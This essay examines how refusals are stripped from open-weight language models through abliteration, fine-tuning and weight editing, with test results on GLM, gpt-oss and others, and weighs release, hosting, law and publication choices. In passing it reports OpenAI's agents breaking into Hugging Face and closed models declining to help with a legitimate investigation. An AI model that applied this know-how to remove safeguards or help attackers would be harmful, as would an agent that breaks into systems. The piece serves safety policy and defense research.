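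The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. It also says it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it didn't adapt its setup to get the best performance from them.

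Open-weight models have improved since then. CAISI scored Kimi K3, another Chinese model, at 32% on a test of exploit development, where GLM-5.2 had scored about 21%. In September, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure of hacking ability, according to Vonk. That gap can still mean a large difference in performance. On the exploit test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best US model 100%. On a harder test, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%.

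Anthropic's results make GLM-5.3 look closer to the closed models than CAISI's do, partly because Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which was five months old by then. Anthropic also counted only complete exploits and scored each attempt separately, while CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial progress.

Both evaluators tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, which most customers can't do. For someone planning an attack, a weaker open-weight model that does what they ask could be more useful than a stronger closed model that may refuse, or whose provider may report them or close their account. The delay also gives defenders a window, which AISI describes as short, to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards.

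### How much attribution contributes

Tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 show that weak safeguards account for much of the models' compliance, without any change to the weights. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit tasks, so there were no refusals for attribution to help remove. GLM-5.3 often complied after a false claim of authorization, so attribution would help only with the requests it still refused.

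Fine-tuning also removes refusals, so even if nobody had discovered the refusal direction, people could still remove them from open-weight models, and some would share the results. Abliteration is more convenient because it needs no harmful answers to train on and software can automate it. NCITE's finding that abliterated models outnumber the alternatives suggests that this convenience matters to the people who share them. The finding doesn't establish how many of them would have used fine-tuning if abliteration weren't available, or whether published research caused the growth.

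The published counts also provide little information about the weight-scoring methods that Wei and colleagues studied. Abliteration removes a direction instead of scoring weights, and neither NPR nor Transformer, which published Stokel-Walker's article, separately counts models that lost their refusals through pruning.

Anthropic's experiment comes closest to measuring what abliteration adds to a capable released model, but the result depends on the comparison. On clearly harmful requests, abliteration cut refusals by at least 78 percentage points compared with simply asking the original model. In the simulated trials, it raised compliance by 36 points compared with a false claim of authorization, and by 8 points compared with supplying the start of the reasoning. The experiment did not compare abliteration with fine-tuning, so it can't show which would have worked better on the same model.

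## Release decisions, hosting rules and law

Modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, and Z.ai couldn't recall them. A developer about to publish a model's weights therefore needs to assess both the model it trained and the version people will have once somebody removes the refusals, because tests of the original may reveal very little about the modified version.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI gave it long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply and to be good at biology scored higher than human experts.

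### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made that version. The researchers took the steps they thought an attacker would take who had technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

To remove the refusals, the team continued the model's reinforcement learning but rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. Another part of the training made the model as capable as possible in biology or hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

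Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could browse the web, though it remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. The original model had not refused any of the hacking tests, so removing refusals couldn't raise its scores there, and the extra training made little difference. No version could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints.

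OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach that level. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

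OpenAI used fine-tuning, which can add skills as well as remove refusals, so its result probably overestimates what someone would get by only deleting the refusal direction. But other attackers could exceed it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data, better software around the model, or further pretraining on the documents they had filtered out might have raised the scores. Tests on modified models measure only what the testers' own attacks achieved. A better attack could achieve more, so the results are not strictly the upper bound on the danger that Tse and colleagues describe.

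Few developers can spend millions of dollars on a test, but many could afford a targeted edit, which cost a few thousand dollars even for a model as large as GLM-5.3. A developer could make the edit privately, check that the refusals are gone and rerun its capability tests. The results would help it estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and one without them. Tse and colleagues recommend estimating this gap before training begins and cite evidence that it widens as models get larger.

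### How much a release adds

OpenAI's second question concerns marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are released − expected harm if they are not

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge openness against existing alternatives, such as closed models and other technologies. Withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already available to download.

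How much an open release helps attackers depends on what they could use instead. Wallace and colleagues compared their modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from the real one with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into harmless parts. If o3's safeguards would have stopped some attackers, the comparison understates how much an open release helps them.

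The team compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models but gave extra training only to gpt-oss. The comparison therefore understated the rival models' worst case and made gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it did.

A series of small increases can also add up to a large one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on a test, and the best open-weight model now scores 45. Four developers in turn release models that each score 4 points higher than the previous best. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the fourth model scores 61. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

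Tse and colleagues try to combine the two in the framework that Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.ai published in November 2026. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. They sort models into three zones. A green model can be fully released, but only if the risk is also acceptable for versions without refusals. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unreleased until the developer has reassessed it.

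The zone boundaries depend on an overall judgment that includes how well society can absorb the harm. Two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones, and a developer that stands to profit from releasing a model would have a conflict of interest when choosing its zone.

### How many developers report these tests

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Only the gpt-oss report included tests in which the developer had deliberately modified the model to make it more dangerous. None mentioned staged release or training for tamper resistance. Six described some selection of training data for safety, several of them in only a few sentences.

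A developer may do more than it reports, and its practices may have changed since the count, which is now over a year old. For example, Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for, but a year later the company released GLM-5.3 in stages.

Even the one reported test covered only fine-tuning, and an edit can still remove refusals from a model that resists fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues want developers to also test other ways of changing a model, including pruning and removing ranks.

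### Which safeguards survive a targeted edit

The table compares a developer's main options.

| Option | What still works after someone edits out the refusals |
|---|---|
| Full release with refusal training | Little or nothing, since the edit removes the safeguard |
| Filters outside the model | Nothing on the user's own computer, if they switch the filters off |
| Staged release | Limits on access, but only until the weights are public |
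| Filtered training data | Gaps in the model's knowledge, unless the user fills them |
| Withheld weights | All the developer's safeguards, since outsiders can't make the edit |

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Axios, it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during that time. Tse and colleagues, whose team included Z.ai employees, write that the company then widened access through its interface and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't say whether those evaluations tested a version of the model without refusals.

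The two-week delay had two possible benefits. Z.ai used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Anthropic later removed most of the model's refusals with a targeted edit. The delay also gave defenders time to find and fix software flaws, and editing the model doesn't undo those fixes. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. That total covers several models and counts flaws found, not flaws fixed, so it doesn't measure what the delay achieved.

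Filtering training data limits what a model knows instead of training it to refuse. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, strict filtering left models with little hazardous biology knowledge for an edit to expose. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's data more lightly, reusing an existing filter for hazardous content and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had learned from the full amount. With refusals trained out of both, the two models did about equally well on biology. So a developer can't assume that filtering has removed the hazardous knowledge. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter out because defenders need much of what attackers use.

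Developers also have options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. A developer can let only approved users download the model, but this protection fails if one of them leaks it. It can also keep some layers on its own servers, so that nobody else has a complete model. But the user's computer and the server must then exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Tse and colleagues mention a newer idea, training a model so that certain dangerous abilities sit in separate modules that the developer can leave out of the release. An attacker can't recover these abilities by deleting part of the model, as they could if only a refusal blocked them. Researchers have shown that this method works only in small models so far.

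Filters are still useful when a company hosts an open-weight model, because customers can't switch them off. They also prevent some accidental harm and deter people without much skill. This protection applies only to the hosted copy.

### What hosting sites can do

Once weights are public, the sites that distribute modified copies are among the few places where anyone can still restrict access. Hugging Face's policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy in *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy also lets the company restrict other models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause allowing this gives no criteria.

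In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that another GLM-5.3 without refusals, from the same uploader, was still available to users who accepted certain conditions. Its name didn't mention hacking. A third version also remained, although its description gave offensive security as its purpose and its creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. A rule about stated purpose may explain why the company treated the first two models differently, but it doesn't explain why the third stayed up. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others.

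Judging a model by its stated purpose is reasonable because a security tester and a criminal might want exactly the same file. GitHub takes a similar approach to tools for making synthetic media. According to its *Synthetic media and AI tools*, GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed, its documentation and the sites it links to. But an uploader can rewrite a model's stated purpose without changing its weights.

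A ban on every model without refusals would be simpler to state but harder to enforce. It would remove models that people use for research and defense, and it would miss models that aren't labeled as lacking refusals. A site would have to test models itself to find those, and Casper and colleagues describe testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem.

People can also move a banned model to another site. In 2025, the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users organized an archive and uploaded the models elsewhere. Removal can still reduce casual use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but that offering everyone a model without refusals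 is different.

License terms are weaker than hosting rules because they depend on someone finding the violation. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original model often disappear when people upload modified copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the license prohibited military use.

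### European law

The European Union's AI Act exempts the developers of many openly licensed models from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

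Publishing the weights makes some of the duties harder to carry out. A developer can evaluate a model before release, but it can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it may never learn of an incident it would have to report. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges this problem. Özcan and colleagues explain that, for open-weight models, the Code emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

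The Act also applies to some people who modify a model. According to Tse and colleagues, a modifier takes on a provider's duties when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, an indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

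A targeted edit comes nowhere near that. Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of GPU time. If each GPU performed 10^15 calculations a second throughout, the total would be

2,200 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 8 × 10^21 calculations

For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, or roughly 400 times as much.

The compute test works reasonably well for changes that add ability, since a large gain usually takes a lot of training. Removing refusals adds almost no ability, but it can give people access to existing abilities in cases where the original model would have refused. The Commission could argue that such an edit significantly changes systemic risk even though it takes little compute, because the test is only indicative. It would still have to identify the person who made the edit, who may be anonymous. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible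 when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### American policy

The United States had no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models when Özcan and colleagues reviewed the law in July 2025. President Biden's 2023 order had set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The remaining measures were voluntary, including a risk management guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that developers could apply to open or closed models. By August 2026, according to Axios, the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as their abilities approached those of closed ones.

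The government also tests models through CAISI, which has voluntary agreements with some American companies. CAISI can test an open-weight model after release without an agreement, as it did with GLM-5.2. Tests after release can warn defenders about what a model can do, but they come too late to affect the decision to release it. Neither a warning nor a voluntary agreement binds the people who later edit the weights.

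### The arguments over open weights

Much of the research on refusals depends on public weights, which also let researchers repeat one another's experiments on a model the developer can't alter or withdraw.

Some uses require a copy of the model's weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building, and people without reliable internet can use one offline. Developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Open weights also let smaller companies compete without paying to train their own model. The size of the economic benefit is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models themselves and relied on figures for open-source software and open science, which may not apply to open-weight models.

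Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, sometimes because these models refuse fewer requests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted help investigating the attack. Leading American models declined because of their safeguards, according to Axios, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

Some people also object to letting a few companies decide what a model may say. The developer of one tool for removing refusals calls safety training "censorship", and told Stokel-Walker that an edited model is simply one that answers. Model developers do make contestable choices about politics, sex and other subjects, and people who disagree have little say in them. Hosting sites can be just as arbitrary. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the site removed models that imitated Xi singing but kept similar ones of Joe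 Biden.

This objection is much stronger for a political question than for a request to write ransomware. But many kinds of refusal share a direction, and the usual edit removes it, so someone who edits a model to discuss politics freely also makes it more willing to help with crime. If they share that model, other people can use it for either purpose.

The main argument against release is that it can't be undone and may harm people who had no part in the decision. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can control its risks, and that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't such evidence. This standard is stricter than marginal risk, under which a developer could release a dangerous model if similar ones were already available.

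Part of the disagreement is over which benefits require public weights. A developer could give auditors and researchers supervised access to a closed model, but it would decide who gets to examine the model. It could give security firms early access, as Z.ai did, although an organization under attack may not be given it. Private use on one's own computer requires a copy of the weights, and anyone who has a copy can edit it.

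These conflicts are sharpest for the most capable models. Tse and colleagues accept simpler evaluations for open-weight models well below the frontier, where similar abilities are already widespread and the benefits of openness are largely the same. For an open-weight model more capable than the best closed ones, they call for the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. Only the monitoring depends on seeing what people do with the weights, and developers can see little of that.

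## Whether to publish interpretability methods

Researchers who publish a way to remove refusals can't take it back, much as a developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Wei et al. and Arditi et al. both published such methods in 2024 and explained why they thought this was acceptable. Enough has happened since to check their reasons.

### Three reasons from 2024

In their impact statement, Wei and colleagues accept that people might use the work to remove safeguards, but they give three reasons for publishing it. First, the Llama 2 chat models they edited already had public base versions without safeguards, so they saw no added risk in editing the chat versions. Second, explaining why refusals are brittle could help developers build stronger ones. Third, the method did not make removing safeguards much easier, because people could already do it with fine-tuning.

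The first reason depends on how well a base model can replace an edited chat model. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so an attacker would have to train it first. It may also refuse some requests, as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues later found. Developers now teach models much of their skill at reasoning and using tools after pretraining, so an edited chat model keeps skills that a base model lacks.

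Some developers don't publish a base model. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss only in its fully trained form, so anyone who wanted a version without refusals had to make one. The first reason is therefore strongest for the two models that Wei and colleagues edited, and much weaker as a defense of publishing the method, which others can try on any later model.

The prediction behind the second reason has held up well in research, where several teams have since used attribution to train refusals that are harder to remove. It has held up less well among developers, since none of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues reviewed came with a report of training for tamper resistance.

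The third reason, about effort, is still reasonable for weight scoring, which takes more work than fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples. Nobody has shown that weight scoring has become popular outside research.

Removing refusals takes expertise as well as computing time, and software that automates abliteration has greatly reduced the expertise needed. Fine-tuning was already cheap in 2024, yet abliterated models have multiplied since then, probably in part because abliteration is more convenient.

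### What Arditi and colleagues expected

Arditi and colleagues first described the refusal direction in a blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), about two months before their paper came out. Like Wei and colleagues, they argued that fine-tuning could already remove refusals cheaply and that every chat model they studied had a public base version. They concluded that the post introduced no new risk, and they included a code notebook that demonstrated the method. They also hoped the result would help people decide whether to publish the weights of more powerful models.

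Arditi and colleagues estimate that their method can remove the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that this "marginally lowers the bar" for attackers, but don't think it substantially changes the risk of releasing open-weight models. They also warn that the risk of misuse, which they considered fairly low at the time, could become significant as models improve.

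The paper's account of the risk fits later events better than the claim of no new risk. In a comment below the blog post, a supervisor of the project counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names and said three of them had over 100,000 downloads. The supervisor was surprised by the paper's influence. The paper had also prompted some research at every leading AI company and a defense from researchers at Meta.

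Other researchers might well have found the method soon anyway. Earlier work had already computed a harmfulness direction and added it to a model's activations to make it refuse more often. The remaining step was to remove such a direction and see whether refusals stopped. If someone else would have published the method eventually, then roughly

extra misuse from publishing = extra misuse per month × months until someone else publishes

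Suppose a method leads to 20 extra frauds a month and another team would have published it six months later. Publishing it now then accounts for about 120 frauds, rather than every fraud ever committed with it. Any defenses the paper leads to would also arrive only about six months sooner. The decision to publish therefore matters less when someone else is likely to rediscover the method, but that doesn't show that publishing was the right choice.

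Arditi commented on the consequences in November 2026, when he told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Stokel-Walker's article was about Hugging Face hosting models with their refusals removed. In it, George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, calls such models "certainly problematic," while a developer of removal software defends them. Stokel-Walker introduces Arditi's remark as an example of wider uncertainty about whether the site should allow these models, so the remark expresses mixed feelings about hosting them and does not retract the paper or its ethics statement.

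### The older argument about capabilities

Before either paper came out, interpretability researchers were already debating whether to publish their work, but they worried mostly that it would speed up the development of more powerful models. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked whether understanding neural networks would do this more than it would help make models safe. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behavior through its internal parts.) According to a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one reason for their post was concern about H3, a new language model design that seemed to draw on interpretability research.

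The case for publishing is that making AI safe will probably take many people, who can't build on work they haven't seen. Publishing also helps newcomers start careers in the field. Researchers tend to test and explain their findings more carefully when they know others will check them.

However, they also describe three ways interpretability could speed up AI development. It could directly reveal how to build a better model, suggest an idea that someone else develops, or help engineers test changes faster. They found two papers on improving models whose authors confirmed that interpretability research had been a main motivation. But they knew of no case in which trying to make a network easier to understand had also made it more capable.

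Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that whether to publish should depend on the project. They suggest sharing risky work with a few trusted people at first and publishing low-risk work widely. They also warn that a record of harmless publication can be misleading, because a few discoveries have most of the impact. A researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

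Their advice would probably not have identified the refusal direction as dangerous. They consider fundamental insights the riskiest, and techniques for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, less risky. Arditi and colleagues found the direction by subtracting one average from another, a technique that other researchers were already using for other concepts. Their result made models no more capable, but it let people use existing capabilities for requests the models would have refused. For this kind of risk, it is better to ask whether someone could use the finding to switch off a safeguard, however simple the technique.

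The people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed widely. Nate Soares wanted a large community whose members share research freely with each other but keep it from everyone else. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy and thought choosing good projects mattered more than publication rules, since research that would directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper made a similar point. With this approach, researchers have to predict the harm before they start, which can be difficult. Nanda's training program later produced the paper on the refusal direction.

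Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* were evenly divided. One argued that publishing clearly helps, because so few people work on interpretability compared with the number improving models. Another admired Anthropic's work on how transformers compute but thought publishing it had been harmful, because it also inspired people to design better models.

Later evidence on capabilities is mixed. In a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan wrote that, as far as he knew, no improvement credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. He still did not conclude that researchers should publish everything, because a single exception could have a large effect. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, credits detailed study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. The disagreement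 is partly about definitions, since the essay counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability.

### Who gains from the same finding

Publishing the method gives attackers a way to edit models that is simpler and takes fewer resources. This helps hobbyists who make edited models, and the people who download them, more than it helps experts who could already fine-tune the model. Abliterated open-weight models had almost no safeguards left when tested on Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Without the published method, some of those users would have found a fine-tuned model instead, so the method accounts for only part of the attackers' gain.

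Defenders have also used these findings. Researchers can read the harm signal in a model's activations to detect dangerous requests, including some that get past its refusals. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", calling them simple and boring but effective. Developers can also use the findings to train refusals that are harder to remove, or run the attack themselves before releasing a model. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 gave the public a much better idea of what that model would do without its refusals.

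But a detector protects only the copies a company hosts, and hardened training comes too late for models already released. Research on the refusal direction may therefore make closed models safer while making existing open-weight models easier to misuse.

The edited models can also be useful to defenders. SC Media reports that a company selling access to models without refusals wants to help security teams "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. In the same report, Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, predicts that people will use such models for harm.

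Whether publication does more good than harm depends on timing and on which models people use. An attack that works on a weak model does little immediate harm, and publishing it gives developers time to improve their safeguards before they release stronger models. If they don't use that time, the attack becomes more dangerous with each release. Developers had more than a year of warning from the 2024 papers before GLM-5.3, but its refusals were still easy to remove.

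### Choices between full publication and silence

Researchers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares the main alternatives.

| Choice | What it could prevent | What it costs replication |
|---|---|---|
| Delay publication | Misuse during the delay, unless someone else finds the method | Nobody outside the team can check the result until later |
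| Notify developers first | New releases with a weakness the developer could have fixed | Little, apart from any delay |
| Withhold code or lists of components | Copying by people who can't rebuild the method | Other teams have to rebuild it and may not know why their results differ |
| Publish with a tested defense | Removal of refusals from later models that use the defense | A delay, or no publication if no defense works |
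| Restrict tools | Use by people with little technical skill | Outside researchers need permission or have to write their own tools |

Delaying publication and notifying developers first are common practices in computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw often tells the company privately and waits a few months before publishing, so that the company can send its users an update that fixes the flaw. This works less well for open-weight models, because an attacker who has a vulnerable copy has no reason to update it. Delay and notification can protect models that developers host themselves or haven't released yet, but not the copies already in circulation.

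It may also be unclear whom to notify. The refusal direction method worked on models from several developers and was likely to work on many others. Telling every affected developer would make a leak more likely. Notification works better when the weakness is specific to one unreleased model. For example, Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave its security partners a chance to report problems while the company could still fix them.

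Withholding code gives more protection for some methods than for others. A competent programmer could reproduce refusal-direction removal from a short description, so keeping the code private would mainly have stopped less skilled people. Weight scoring takes more work to reproduce. Wei and colleagues shared their code on a project website, though they could have given it only to researchers who asked.

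A list of a model's safety-critical parameters can be immediately useful to someone who wants to edit that model, but other researchers may need only the general pattern. A team could share the list privately and publish only the number of parameters, how they are spread across the network, and the test results. This achieves little if the code that finds the parameters is public, because anyone can then regenerate the list. Withholding the list also makes it harder to check whether two methods find the same parameters.

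Interpretability already has trouble with replication. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared. Withholding code would make such problems harder to resolve. It could also hide weak defenses, such as the two that Qi, Wei and colleagues exposed by repeating the published tests.

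Publishing an attack with a defense gives developers something they can use immediately. Kuo and colleagues published a defense, ART, alongside their attack, though it left most of the problem unsolved. A more promising defense comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who edit a finished model's weights to make its refusals harder to remove. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) reports that this defense reduced the standard attack's success rate on a Llama 3 model from 85% to 1.8%. The success rate stayed below 10% across six model families. The team also reports that its method takes 30 to 450 times fewer resources to optimize than defenses that require training.

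This defense cut an automated removal tool's success rate from 88.7% to 18%, but that is still ten times the standard attack's success rate on the defended Llama model. A defense tested on only one attack can therefore look much stronger than it is. Requiring researchers to publish a defense with every attack could also suppress evidence of weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, and developers need that evidence when they decide whether to release a model.

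Restricting tools would reduce the convenience that seems to have made abliteration popular. A hosting site could refuse to distribute software designed only to remove refusals, while leaving general interpretability tools available. But general tools also record activations and edit weights, so a skilled person could use them to write a replacement. Restricting the general tools too would hurt researchers who study refusals or test defenses.

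A participant in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post quoted an argument that secrecy is especially harmful for tools, because software improves when thousands of people use it, report faults and make small changes. The quoted writer would accept AI progress arriving about six months earlier if that meant everyone could examine their models with good tools. The argument is weaker for software that automatically removes safety behavior, because improving it also helps people who want a model to comply with harmful requests.

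For a simple method that already works on public models, the most useful restrictions are probably on ready-made software and on detailed instructions for editing the most capable models. Keeping the basic finding secret would do little to prevent misuse and would stop developers from learning about the weakness. The case for delaying publication is stronger when a method is hard to reproduce, gives attackers a new ability and affects a model that its developer can still fix before release. Researchers would also need to set a publication date, since a delay without one can become permanent.

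### If neurons are easier to read

Recent work suggests that a model's internal parts may be easier to understand than researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued against the standard view that many neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if you consider their positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

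These findings could make refusals easier to locate and remove, but this is an untested inference. If a neuron mainly supports refusals, deleting it should damage other abilities less than deleting a neuron with several functions. A person could also check an attribution score by looking at what activates the neuron, which might help distinguish neurons that support a refusal from those that only respond to its topic.

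There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. A neuron could have one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, and deleting the neuron would remove both. Many neurons with clear functions could contribute to the same refusal, so an attacker might still have to find most of them. Backup neurons might also compensate for the ones an attacker deletes.

Attackers may not need interpretable neurons, since they can already disable refusal in many models by removing a direction from the model's activations, without understanding the neurons involved. Better localization would help them most with models that resist this attack, or if they wanted to remove one kind of refusal and leave the rest. Defenders could use it to check whether a model's refusals depend on too few neurons and, if so, retrain the model before release.

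Someone in the 2023 discussion asked whether researchers should publish a tool that explained every part of a network in simple terms. One respondent thought the answer was unclear, because publication is mainly valuable for speeding up interpretability research, and such a tool would have largely completed that research. The tool would also identify the parts responsible for refusals. A developer could use that information to improve its next model, but anyone with a copy of an existing open-weight model could use it to remove the refusals.
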